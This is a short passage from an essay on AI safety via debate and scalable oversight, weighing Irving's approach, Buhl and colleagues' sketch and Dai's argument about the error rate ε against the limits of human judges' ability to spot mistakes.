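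Irving's approach looks more promising for technical research, where most questions have answers and researchers have some experience of where their methods fail. Buhl and colleagues' sketch is limited to questions about AI research and leaves out value judgements. Dai's argument about ε itself is stronger, because a system can decline the right questions only if somebody recognises which ones are beyond the judges' ability. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident about code whose defects they had missed. Physicists learned the limits of Newton's theory from measurements that conflicted with it, but philosophers rarely have comparable evidence.
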